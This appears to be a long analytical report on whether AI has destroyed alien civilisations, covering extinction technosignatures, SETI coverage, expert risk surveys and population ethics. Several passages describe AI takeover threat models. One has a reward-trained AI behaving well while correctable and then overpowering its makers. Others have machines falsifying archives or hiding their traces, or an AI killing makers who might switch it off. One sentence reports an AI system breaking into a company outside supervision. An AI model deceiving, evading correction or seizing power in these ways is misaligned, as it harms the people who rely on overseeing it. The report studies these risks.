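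Setting off all the world's nuclear weapons would release a weak flash of gamma rays. From eight times Earth's distance from the Sun, it would look about as bright as a known gamma-ray burst 130 million light years away. A nuclear war around another star would have to release at least a billion times more energy for us to see its flash. We would have a better chance of detecting the aftermath. Fallout would make the planet's air glow perhaps ten times more brightly in the green light of oxygen, and nitrogen oxides from the explosions would deplete the ozone layer. Dust raised by the war would hide some of this, and a large asteroid impact raises dust too, so Stevens and colleagues would want several independent signs in quick succession before concluding that there had been a war.

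An engineered disease would leave many bodies, which would give off methanethiol as they decayed. This sulphur gas has no known source except life. Starlight would soon break it down, leaving ethane, which is easier to detect. The extra ethane and methane would fade within about a year if only the intelligent species died, but the gases would keep entering the air for about 30 years if the disease killed every animal.

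Runaway replicators, often called "grey goo", are tiny machines that copy themselves out of living matter. They could convert a quarter of Earth's biomass in as little as a few weeks, according to one estimate cited by Stevens and colleagues. They would leave dust and deserts of very fine grains. Such a surface brightens sharply when the light comes from directly behind the observer, because each grain then hides its own shadow. This effect brightens the Moon by around 40%.

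Pollution can outlast all of these. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases once common in refrigerators and sprays, stay in the air for 10 to 100,000 years, depending on the type. If astronomers found only the long-lived types, they could tell that production had stopped, but not whether the civilisation had died out or had banned the gases. A civilisation might also dump nuclear waste into its star, which would then show too much of the rare element praseodymium, or leave so much debris around its planet that it formed a ring.

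| Cause or source | Trace | How long it lasts | What it would take to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Green glow, lost ozone, dust | Up to about 5 years | Better spectra than those of 2015, ideally from before and after |
| Engineered disease | Ethane and methane | 1 to 30 years | Infrared spectra taken at the right moment |
| Runaway replicators | Dust and fine sand | More than 1,000 years | Precise brightness measurements around the planet's orbit |
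| Industrial gases | CFCs | 10 to 100,000 years | The James Webb Space Telescope, for ten times Earth's level |
| Waste dumped in the star | Praseodymium | More than 100,000 years | Spectra of stars at least 1.5 times as heavy as the Sun |
| Orbital debris | A ring | Less than 100,000 years | Future transit missions |

Stevens and colleagues expected the Webb telescope, which launched six years later, to be able to study Earth-like planets in detail mainly around small stars about 33 light years away. They looked to PLATO, a planned planet-hunting satellite, and the coming generation of ground-based Extremely Large Telescopes for more and better targets. The search would be cheap because astronomers want these data anyway.

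Timing is the main difficulty. The number of planets showing a trace at any moment is the rate at which civilisations die multiplied by how long the trace lasts. Garrett's figures imply 100 million dead civilisations, the highest number considered so far, or about one death per century. At that rate, a trace that lasts five years would be visible on some planet in the galaxy only 5% of the time, while one that lasts 100,000 years would be present on about 1,000 planets. But only a few hundred of the galaxy's 100 billion or so stars lie within 33 light years, so the chance that any of those 1,000 planets is among them is a few in a million. (This is a rough calculation made for this report.) Finding no ruins nearby is therefore almost no evidence of how many civilisations have died.

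*Dust to Dust* (2026) reaches a similar view by imagining an alien who visits Earth at a random moment in its past. Radio broadcasting has existed for about 100 years and farming for about 10,000, so the visitor would almost certainly miss both. The paper therefore recommends looking for relics that, without upkeep, would remain recognisably artificial for far longer than our own technology. According to *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), large rigid structures in space would collapse or drift within a few centuries to several thousand years, but swarms of solar collectors could stay in stable orbits much longer. If many civilisations built things that lasted, their early deaths alone would not explain why we see nothing.

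The best-preserved relics might be in our own solar system. Henrique, Sheikh and Fields (2026) note in *Solar System Surface Technosignatures* that the Moon and similar bodies have no tectonic or biological activity to bury or destroy an artefact, so one might stay visible for up to hundreds of millions of years. There is no evidence of any such artefact, and somebody would have had to bring or send it here.

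### Who or what killed them?

Stevens and colleagues do not analyse AI as a cause of a civilisation's destruction. They mention it only indirectly, when they suggest that a planet's CFC production might stop because its civilisation had "surpassed (or succumbed to) a technological Singularity". The omission makes sense, because an AI could launch the missiles, release the virus or design the replicators, and the planet's air would look the same as if its inhabitants had done so themselves.

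The table below compares four possible finds with four explanations. "Departure" covers makers who moved away and makers who willingly let machines succeed them.

| Find | AI killed its makers | War without AI | Natural disaster | Departure | What could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned atmosphere | Fits | Fits | Fits only if the gases or dust could be natural | Fits if only old pollution is left | Fallout would point to war, but not to who started it |
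| Waste heat without a biosphere | Fits well | Fits if machines outlasted the war | Fits if machines outlasted the disaster | Fits well | Nothing visible from a distance |
| Working probe | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Its memory, if home kept sending it news until the end |
| Readable archive | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | A dated account of the last years that agrees with the ruins |

Waste heat from a planet with no biosphere would be the most suggestive thing to see through a telescope, since it would mean that machines were still running where nothing lived. Suppose, using invented numbers, that all four explanations start out equally likely, and that such heat has a 50% chance of appearing after either a killing by AI or a voluntary departure, and a 5% chance after either a war or a natural disaster. Seeing the heat would raise the probability of a killing by AI from 25% to 45%, but it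 would raise the probability of a departure by the same amount, so it would not help to tell the two apart.

An archive is the only find in the table that could settle the matter, but its makers may have stopped writing before the end, and if the machines wrote the last part, they may have had reasons to lie. The broad definition of destruction is also hard to apply, because it counts an AI-run war only if the makers would have survived without AI, which no crater or isotope could show. Even with enormous archives, historians still disagree about what would have happened in wars on Earth without particular people or weapons.

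### How geologists do it

Geologists and palaeontologists also have to explain events that happened once, long ago, and cannot be repeated. *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (Cleland, 2002) argues that this does not make their work inferior to laboratory science. SERC's *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*, also by Cleland, describes how they look for a "smoking gun", a trace that, taken with the rest of the evidence, supports one explanation better than its rivals. For example, the death of the dinosaurs had many proposed explanations until geologists found a thin layer rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, and later a crater of the right age.

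Cleland's justification is what the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. Most events leave far more traces than anyone needs to work out that they happened. A broken window scatters hundreds of pieces of glass, and a handful is enough to show that it broke. The death of a civilisation would leave a great many traces, so a single well-chosen one, such as a surviving log of the machines' last orders, might in principle be decisive.

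*Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) objects that this conclusion doesn't follow, because an event can leave more than enough traces while researchers still can't tell which explanation is right. The objection is especially strong here, because most of the traces would be on the ground, and telescopes would show us the whole planet as a single point of light.

The comparison with geology also fails in more basic ways. *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science* (Cleland) argues that scientists judge hypotheses about the past by how well they explain puzzling associations among traces found in the field. Palaeontologists knew that the dinosaurs had died out and had bones to explain. Nobody has the remains of another civilisation, so a theory of AI destruction has nothing to explain yet except silence. Geologists can also study present-day asteroids and volcanoes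 to learn what traces they leave, whereas nobody has seen what an AI takeover leaves behind. Unlike an asteroid, a superintelligence might also conceal its traces.

### How much of the sky have people searched?

*How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) measures how thorough sixty years of listening have been by treating the search as a haystack with eight dimensions. These are a signal's position in space (three dimensions), strength, frequency, bandwidth, polarisation and repetition rate, and a search can miss a signal in any of them. The haystack includes every signal that repeats at least once a year, at a frequency between 10 megahertz and 115 gigahertz, from a transmitter within about 33,000 light years that is at least as powerful as the planetary radar at Arecibo.

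By one estimate, the large radio searches had together covered $6.0 \times 10^{-18}$ of the "haystack" of possible signals. If the haystack were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined about 8,000 litres. One major survey of 692 stars found nothing, but its results can't rule out one-megawatt beacons that broadcast constantly and are scattered through space less than a light year apart.

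An earlier estimate by Jill Tarter and colleagues was even smaller. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) reports that it ranged from $5 \times 10^{-26}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-18}$, depending on whether a transmitter lasts for 100 years or three billion. So how much searching is enough depends on how long civilisations, or their machines, survive.

Progress since then has been slow on this scale. Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*, plan to watch the point in the sky directly opposite the Sun. Anyone in that direction would see Earth crossing the Sun's face and might choose that moment to send a message. The team found no signal in three trial nights with the Allen Telescope Array in California. The full survey should take about four years and would cover between $5.1 \times 10^{-21}$ and $3.1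 \times 10^{-20}$ of the haystack, at most about half a percent of what Wright and colleagues had already counted. Sheikh and colleagues also say that nobody has yet explored any radio frequency thoroughly.

These fractions could understate or overstate how thorough the searches have been. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) points out that the haystack gives equal weight to likely and very unlikely places to look, and that it favours high frequencies. If most transmitters used a few obvious frequencies, searches could have covered far more of the likely places than $6 \times 10^{-18}$ suggests. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) warns that the list of dimensions may be incomplete, and each added dimension makes the haystack vastly larger. Searches can also miss signals within the part they have covered. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026)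 claims that the UCLA search outperforms others with the same telescope, partly because its software catches signals whose frequency drifts quickly, as can happen when the transmitter is on a spinning planet.

*Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) addresses the more direct question of how likely we are to have noticed a signal by now if the galaxy currently contains $N$ of them. That probability is the $d$ of the Bayesian standard, and a failure to detect anything is significant only if $d$ is large. It is probably even smaller for civilisations that AI has destroyed, because a radio search can find them only if something is still transmitting after their death.

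### What would one confirmed case change?

A single confirmed case would rule out an answer of zero, which is about 44% likely for our galaxy under the ranges used by Sandberg and colleagues. It would also give a first measurement of how common such cases are. If astronomers had examined a fair sample of a thousand stars and found one planet where AI had killed its makers, the simplest estimate for a galaxy of 100 billion stars would be 100 million cases. With only one find, the usual 95% range would be wide, from about 2.5 million to 560 million, but still much narrower than the present range, which starts at zero.

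Observing one civilisation destroyed by its own AI would raise the estimate of $k$, the share of AI builders destroyed this way, by an amount that depends on prior beliefs. If every value from 0% to 100% had seemed equally likely, the expected share would rise from 50% to about 67%. If only 1% and 99% had seemed possible, and equally likely, it would rise from 50% to 98%.

Both calculations assume that we are as likely to find one kind of civilisation as another, and *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that. Suppose that civilisations are loud for a small fraction $\eta$ of the time, and that while loud they are $b$ times brighter than when quiet. A source that is $b$ times brighter is visible $\sqrt{b}$ times as far away, and so throughout $b^{3/2}$ times the volume. We should therefore expect to detect a loud one first if

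$$\eta\, b^{3/2} > 1$$

If civilisations are loud for only a millionth of the time, being 10,000 times brighter while loud is enough to reach this threshold. If dying makes them loud, the first one we find could well be dying, even if nearly all the others live long, quiet lives with their AI. In the same way, exploding stars are rare but are often the only individual stars we can make out in a distant galaxy.

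## May we reason about other civilisations from our own?

Anyone who describes how AI develops among other species has to start from how it develops here. Garrett does this openly. With Earth as his only example, he expects AI to outpace space travel "across all emerging technical civilizations", and thinks that all of them will probably misjudge what AI will do to them.

### Analogy and mechanism

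We might argue by analogy that because other civilisations have technology, as we do, they probably also have our rivalries and our haste. This argument works only if technology tends to come with rivalry and haste, and we can't check whether it does when we have only one civilisation to look at.

An argument by mechanism starts from conditions that produce the same result wherever they occur. For example, liquid that runs downhill for long enough cuts channels in any ground it can wear away. On Saturn's moon Titan, liquid methane has cut river channels at about 180 degrees Celsius below zero. Someone could have correctly predicted these channels from the behaviour of liquids, but would have been wrong to predict fishermen there just because Earth's rivers have them.

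Of the ways AI could destroy us, the one that seems most likely to apply to other civilisations doesn't depend on human bodies, nations or markets. Suppose a civilisation trains an AI by rewarding what it does. Many different goals would lead the AI to behave well while its makers can still correct it, so they can't infer its goal from its good behaviour. If the goal is bad and the AI can outplan them, they may find out too late.

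But the mechanism does depend on how a civilisation builds AI. It requires that the builders train their AI without fully understanding the result, that the AI become stronger than they and their other machines combined, and that it gain real power before they discover the fault. A species that wrote every line of its AI's reasoning by hand might never face this problem. So even if the mechanism is sound, it shows only that builders who meet these conditions are in danger. To estimate $k$, the share of AI builders destroyed by their own AI, we would also need to know how many builders meet them.

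Accounts of how an AI would kill its makers rely more heavily on analogy. In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests that an AI could spread new pathogens, or start a nuclear war by persuading people or hacking into early warning systems. These methods would work only on makers who catch diseases as we do or keep nuclear missiles ready. Russell's answer is that chimpanzees could not list the ways humans might wipe them out either. That is a fair point, but it replaces the specific methods with a general claim that a stronger mind will find some way to destroy a weaker one.

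### One case, and no result yet

Earth is a sample of one, and we don't yet know how it turns out. If every value of $k$ seemed equally likely at the start, and AI had destroyed $s$ of the $n$ builders whose fate we knew, the expected value of $k$ would be

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

We do not know any builder's fate, including our own, so both $s$ and $n$ are 0. The formula gives one half, which is the average of the values we assumed. If humanity lived safely with superintelligence for a million years, $n$ would become 1 and the estimate would fall to one third.

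Biologists also have only one living planet to study, but they can look for traits that evolved on it more than once. Eyes have evolved independently dozens of times, so it is reasonable to expect them on other planets with light and animals. We have no comparable set of independent cases for AI. The laboratories that build it read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and often buy the same chips, so a problem found in ten of them is much closer to one case than to ten.

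Earth shows that at least one technological species builds AI, which is evidence about $a$, the share of civilisations that do so. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only a civilisation that has at least imagined AI would ask how many civilisations AI has destroyed.

### Four assumptions and some awkward aliens

Garrett assumes that civilisations contain rival groups, that they build AI before they settle other planets, that their AI comes to pursue its own goals, and that they fail to work together to control it. Each of these assumptions could be false for some civilisations.

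On Earth the rivalry is real. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that AI companies were "locked in a race to get there first". But suppose a single state conquers an alien planet in its Bronze Age and still governs it eight thousand years later, when somebody invents the computer. Nobody there loses anything by waiting another century. Evolution may well need competition to produce intelligent animals, so most intelligent species have probably had rivals at some time, but the rivalry could end before they build AI. Such an empire would avoid Garrett's automated war and much of the pressure to hurry. Even if it worked slowly and carefully, it could still train a machine with the wrong goals.

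Whether a species develops AI before it settles other planets depends partly on the size of its own planet and the distance to the next. A single-stage rocket must weigh $e^{\Delta v/v_e}$ times as much at launch as when its fuel is gone, where $\Delta v$ is the total change in speed it needs and $v_e$ is the speed of its exhaust. With exhaust at 3.5 kilometres a second, that is about 15 times for reaching orbit from Earth but only about 3 times from a planet like Mars. Some of the planets around the star TRAPPIST-1 pass within about 1.5 million kilometres of each other, while Mars never comes much closer to us than 55 million. A species on a small planet with a habitable neighbour that close might have cities on both before it developed AI. Humans walked on the Moon decades before they had a computer that could hold a decent conversation. Such species could be rare, though, because a small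 planet may not keep its air.

It is also unclear how much settling other planets would help. Garrett thinks a species on several planets could survive losing one to AI, but a superintelligence could presumably send a radio message that would reach a neighbouring planet in minutes.

The makers' AI need not have goals of its own. A cautious species might build thousands of separate programs, one to predict harvests and another to prove theorems, none of which makes plans or remembers the previous request. Another species might improve its own brains and never build a separate mind. Most makers would feel some temptation to go further, because a machine that can carry out a plan is more useful than one that only answers questions. On Earth, OpenAI's technology has already broken into the AI company Hugging Face while operating outside human supervision. Programs without goals could also do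 terrible damage if misused. Russell thinks misuse by humans is the greater risk for the next year or two. However, the strict definition would not count a civilisation that its own members destroyed with obedient machines.

If a species communicated by scent and couldn't fake the scents, treaties restricting AI would be much easier to enforce than on Earth, where Garrett expects governments to bend the rules. An inspector could ask the staff of any laboratory whether they were training a forbidden AI, and rely on the answer. But a species with no experience of lying might be helpless against the first liar it met, which could easily be its AI.

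We don't even know that humans will fail to coordinate. This year Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. But in July more than 1,000 technology employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, and in August OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

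A coherent exception can refute a claim about all civilisations, but not a claim about most of them. If each assumption held for 80% of builders, independently of the others, all four would hold for 41% of them. At 50% each, that falls to 6%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has better ones. Even accurate percentages wouldn't give $k$, because a civilisation that escaped Garrett's route could still be destroyed by its AI in another way.

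### What do experts expect on Earth?

The research group AI Impacts has polled AI researchers since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) gives the results of the latest round, held in December 2024. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues, and about 10% replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

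The main question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes it from the 2023 round. The question sets no deadline, and it combines extinction with a loss of power that would count only under the broad definition.

The experts' median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers fell between 1% and 25%, and that some reached 100%. He thinks outsiders can usually trust experts when they agree, but these experts disagree widely.

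In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a different outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Losing a tenth of the population would not in itself end a civilisation, since Europe lost a much larger share of its people to the Black Death and its civilisation survived.

Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg gave the highest answers. Some researchers have also published their own figures. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, writes about the chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems".

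| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 1,580 AI researchers took part | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A panel of AI experts | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Omni | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or a comparable loss of control, before 2050 | From low to 60–80%, and some thought too little is known to say |
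| Irving | One AI researcher | Everyone dies | About 50% |

The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) report that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. They also cite a reported estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor quoted by Prothom Alo, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific".

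Survey results depend heavily on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Samples can also overrepresent people who are worried about AI. When the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5%.

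The wording of the question also affects the answers, at least for dates. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The extinction figures seem less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four versions of the question in 2023 gave similar results, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the fourth.

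A researcher can also take the risk seriously while worrying more about something else. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an open-ended survey of over 4,000 AI researchers. Portfolio reports that only 3% of them named existential risk as their main concern. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could easily be among the other 97%.

### Would a correct figure for Earth apply elsewhere?

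Even if 10% is exactly right for Earth, and a thousand other civilisations have built advanced AI, we can't conclude that AI destroyed about a hundred of them.

That would follow if each builder faced an independent 10% risk. But an expert might say 10% because they think there is a one in ten chance that no mind can control a stronger one. In that case AI destroyed either all thousand civilisations or none. Another expert might say 10% mainly because of the way American and Chinese companies compete, which is no evidence about any other planet. The survey answer would be the same in all three cases. Portfolio notes more generally that these probabilities are judgements about an unprecedented risk, not measured frequencies.

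The best argument for using the figure treats Earth as a random draw from all the builders. If we knew nothing that set Earth apart, our probability for Earth should equal our expected value of $k$, and the first two experts would both expect a hundred deaths on average. But the experts know about Earth's companies, governments and current methods of training AI, and their estimates depend on that knowledge, since without it they would have little reason to say 10%.

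The AI Impacts question covers both the chance that humans build dangerous AI and what happens if they do, whereas $k$ concerns only civilisations that have built it. An answer of 10% could mean a 40% chance of building it and a 25% chance of dying as a result, or certainty of building it and a 10% chance of dying. One reader commenting on Hanania's article suggested that much of the probability of survival comes from AI never surpassing humans, and another suggested that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict the technology.

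The estimates of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel depend heavily on such conditions. Its median estimate for 2100 is five times higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. To apply either figure to another civilisation, we would need to know how fast its AI had developed, which we can't learn from the panel's forecasts.

### If and then

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised a habit he had found in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A writer supposes that some technology might become possible, then describes consequences that demand attention now. By the end of the sentence, a mere possibility has become something we must prepare for, although nobody has given any further reason to believe in it. (Nordmann also thought that ethical concern is scarce and that such speculation wastes it, a complaint that belongs with the comparison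 to present harm.)

Garrett's paper argues this way. It begins with the "assumption" that other technical civilisations arise and go on to build superintelligence. It concludes that the "implied longevity timescales" of those civilisations, which follow only from what Garrett assumed, underscore the need to regulate AI on Earth.

Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that ethicists who avoided speculative scenarios would leave new technology without guidance and lose some of the best ways of finding out which issues matter most. We can hardly judge that a possibility deserves no attention without first giving it some. She thought we should avoid wasting ethical concern by thinking harder about what we value.

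Armin Grunwald took a position between them in *From Speculative Nanoethics to Explorative Philosophy of Nanotechnology* (2010). He accepted much of the criticism of speculation that claims to give practical guidance, but defended exploratory work that clarifies concepts and examines the assumptions behind visions of the future.

Grunwald's distinction seems right here. Nordmann objects to dropping the "if" from a conditional claim, but a careful writer can keep it. If a technology has a 10% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of causing disaster when it does, the risk is 5%, which may be well worth acting on. This defence helps much less with civilisations that have already been destroyed, because nobody can save them and nobody has a defensible number to replace the 10%.

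Speculation about other civilisations is still useful for finding hidden assumptions. Imagining a planet without rivalry, for example, makes it easier to notice how much Garrett's argument depends on it. People can also list ways a civilisation could lose to its AI without knowing of any that did, just as engineers can list ways a bridge could fail without an example of each. Imagined cases can also test values. Anyone unsure whether it would be a loss for a civilisation to willingly let machines succeed it can learn something about their own views by thinking it through, whether or not it has ever happened.

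None of this shows how often civilisations are destroyed by their own AI. A novelist could describe a thousand such cases in consistent detail without making it any more likely that one has happened.

### From human fears to dead aliens and back

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. Their median was 10.0%, the same as the human researchers', and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among the researchers. But language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about this debate, and they may only be repeating it. Their agreement should hardly make anyone more confident in the 10%.

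Claims about destroyed civilisations can restate human opinion in the same way. People who fear that AI will destroy humanity may assume that other civilisations face the same danger and conclude that many have died of it. They may then cite those deaths as a reason to take the danger on Earth more seriously.

An example with invented numbers shows the mistake. Suppose you begin with a 1% probability that advanced AI is lethal to its makers. You then hear arguments, based entirely on what is happening on Earth, that you consider 11 times as likely to arise if AI is lethal as if it isn't. Your odds go from 1:99 to 1:9, or 10%. You now infer from the same arguments that AI has probably killed other civilisations. If you count those deaths as new evidence of equal strength, your odds become 11:9, or 55%. If you repeat this step, you reach 93%, even though you have learned nothing since you were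 at 10%.

Our fears about AI may also reflect human psychology. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, Broad and Metz quote James Hammitt, who directs a centre for risk analysis at Harvard and says that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. His example is flying, which frightens people more than driving, although driving is more dangerous. AI may still deserve the fear, but if some of it comes from AI being new, we repeat the error when we apply that fear to other civilisations.

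The silence of the sky does not depend on what humans believe, but it is not evidence for or against civilisations having died along with their AI. The remains of a dead civilisation would be evidence, and they would not depend on human beliefs either.

Garrett also says that effective regulation may be impossible for us and for every other technical civilisation, yet he urges humanity to achieve it. If nearly all civilisations die within 200 years of adopting AI, many of them presumably had astronomers who noticed the same silence and published the same warning. If such warnings hardly ever help, there is little reason to expect this one to help us. If they often help, many of those civilisations survived, and the figure of 100 to 200 years no longer follows.

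## How bad is the loss of a civilisation we never knew?

AI may have destroyed anywhere from zero to about 100 million civilisations in our galaxy. We can ask how bad one such loss would be without knowing whether any has happened. The answer depends on whether the victims matter morally, what they lost, and how we compare outcomes with different numbers of lives.

### Do unknown aliens matter?

Someone has moral status if what happens to them matters for their own sake. Many philosophers think this requires only sentience, the capacity to have good or bad experiences. On this view, aliens who could suffer would have moral status even if they couldn't do arithmetic, and so would their sentient animals. But a species that built cities and computers without feeling anything would have no moral status.

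Others think that moral status comes from rational agency, the ability to act for reasons. Immanuel Kant, the best-known defender of this view, applied it to all rational beings, not only humans. Any species that can build AI presumably has moral status on this view, even if it feels nothing, though its infants and animals may not.

Views that base moral status on relationships are the least favourable to unknown aliens, since no human has heard from them. But the aliens presumably had families and friends, and if those ties are enough, the aliens have moral status. If only ties to us counted, it would be hard to explain why it is wrong to kill a hermit whom nobody knows. Relationships better explain why we owe more to some people than to others.

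Some beings might matter more than others. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) consider weighting animals by the number of neurons in their cortex. A human has about 2,875 times as many as a mouse. The same rule would give an alien with ten times our neurons ten times our weight, and a large enough machine mind might outweigh all the people it killed. Tarsney and Thomas object that such weights conflict with equal consideration, and that any principle that discounts animals will probably discount some humans too.

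A death is just as bad for the person who dies, however far away or long ago it happens. If we discounted past deaths by 1% for every year since, ten billion deaths 2,400 years ago would count for less than one death today, which is absurd whether they happened on Earth or elsewhere. People tend to care more about the future than the past, but Tarsney and Thomas note that nobody has found this easy to justify.

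The best argument for partiality is about what we owe to others. A parent who rescues her own child before two strangers need not think that her child's death would be a greater loss to the world than theirs. Humans can likewise care more about Earth without thinking that alien deaths are less bad. Wilkinson makes a similar distinction in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Whether the ancient Egyptians were happy or suffered matters morally, but our decisions should not depend on it, because we cannot affect it.

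A more radical partialist could deny that anything is good or bad except from somebody's point of view. On this view, the destruction was terrible from the aliens' point of view but didn't matter from ours, and there is no further fact about how bad it was. The view is consistent, but it applies equally to a famine among strangers on Earth.

### What do the victims lose?

Suppose an AI kills all ten billion members of a civilisation, and a trillion good lives would otherwise have followed. A trillion is modest, since at ten billion new lives per century the civilisation would reach it in 10,000 years.

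The ten billion alive at the time lose the rest of their lives. The trillion who would have lived later never exist, and people disagree about whether that is a loss to anyone. A culture also disappears, and perhaps a kind of mind found nowhere else. For example, aliens who sensed magnetic fields might have used them to make art that no other species could have invented or enjoyed.

One way to test whether a culture has value of its own is to imagine that the aliens had painlessly forgotten their history, music and languages and adopted a neighbour's, and that everybody was just as happy as before. The calculations below count only welfare, so people who think something valuable would still have been lost would need to add that loss. An AI that kept perfect archives would preserve part of that value, but nobody would be living that way any more.

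### The same deaths on four views

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. To compare four axiologies, let a full, good life have a welfare of 100, and a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it a welfare of 0. The AI kills the ten billion halfway through their lives, so each gets 50 instead of 100. Each of the trillion would have had 100. For now, assume nobody else has ever existed.

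- On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, $V = \sum_i w_i$.
- On the average view, it is the sum divided by the number of people who ever live, $V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i$.
- On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some level $c$, so $V = \sum_i (w_i - c)$. The table uses a level of 20.
- On a simple person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. The loss is $\sum_i (w_i^{\text{spared}} - w_i^{\text{killed}})$, added up over people who exist in both outcomes.

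| View | Loss from the early deaths | Loss from the missing trillion | Whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.5 trillion | 100 trillion | 100.5 trillion |
| Average | 50 points | 0 | 50 points |
| Critical-level ($c = 20$) | 0.5 trillion | 80 trillion | 80.5 trillion |
| Person-affecting | 0.5 trillion | 0 | 0.5 trillion |

On the total view, the people who die account for only about 0.5% of the loss. Someone who finds that hard to accept may prefer the person-affecting view, but on that view the loss is the same whether a trillion good lives would have followed or none.

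The average view has a different problem. The trillion lives add nothing to the loss here because they would have been exactly as good as the full lives of the ten billion. The loss would still be 50 points if the whole civilisation had consisted of ten people.

The total view implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of people with wonderful lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. A positive critical level avoids this, but it implies that a large enough number of mildly good lives would be worse than a population in which everyone is miserable. If each of the trillion would have had a welfare of 10, below the critical level of 20, preventing their lives would count as a gain of 10 trillion, even though they would have been glad to be alive.

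The person-affecting loss also depends on what we compare the destruction with. In *The Further Future*, Parfit imagines that we choose a risky policy and that a catastrophe later kills thousands of people who would never have been born under a safe one. If their lives were still well worth living, the risky policy was not worse for them. The same could be true of a civilisation that began developing AI two centuries before the AI killed anyone. Two centuries of AI would have changed who met whom and who was born, so perhaps none of the ten billion would have existed without it. They lost 0.5 trillion compared with a history in which the AI spared them, but they may have lost nothing compared with one in which nobody developed AI. Most people would still say that the developers did something terrible, which suggests that the person-affecting view leaves something out.

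### What if the AI flourishes?

The figures so far exclude the AI's own welfare. Suppose that the AI is sentient and makes a thousand trillion copies of itself, each with a welfare of 100. On the total view, the copies' lives are worth about a thousand times the loss. On the average view, they reduce the loss from 50 points to 0.0005. On the person-affecting view, the original AI's gain counts, because the AI existed before the killing and would have existed without it, but the welfare of its later copies does not.

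But this doesn't show that the killing made things better. If the AI could have left its makers one star and taken the rest of the galaxy, there would have been nearly as many copies, and the makers and their descendants would have lived too. On the total view, the killing is an improvement only if the makers would otherwise have prevented enough of those machine lives. They might have done so, for example by switching the AI off.

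Even then, the AI would have wronged its makers. An axiology ranks outcomes, which doesn't settle whether an act wrongs somebody. A conqueror who wipes out a people wrongs them even if his descendants live happily on the land for a thousand years. If makers willingly give way to machines, the machines may flourish just as much without anyone having killed the makers. If the AI can't be held responsible for what it does, the people who released it may have wronged everyone who had no say in its release.

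We also don't know whether such an AI would feel anything. On the total view, a 10% chance that the thousand trillion copies are sentient would still have an expected value about a hundred times as large as the loss. If they were sentient and miserable, their number would make the catastrophe far worse.

### What if the lives were bad?

Destroying a civilisation full of suffering also prevents suffering. If each of the trillion future lives would have had a welfare of −10, preventing them avoids 10 trillion units of suffering, twenty times the welfare that the ten billion lost by dying early. Animals could also change the result. Suppose each person has 100 units of welfare but eats a thousand farmed animals in a lifetime, each with a welfare of −0.2. The animals' welfare adds up to −200, so each further human life lowers total welfare by 100.

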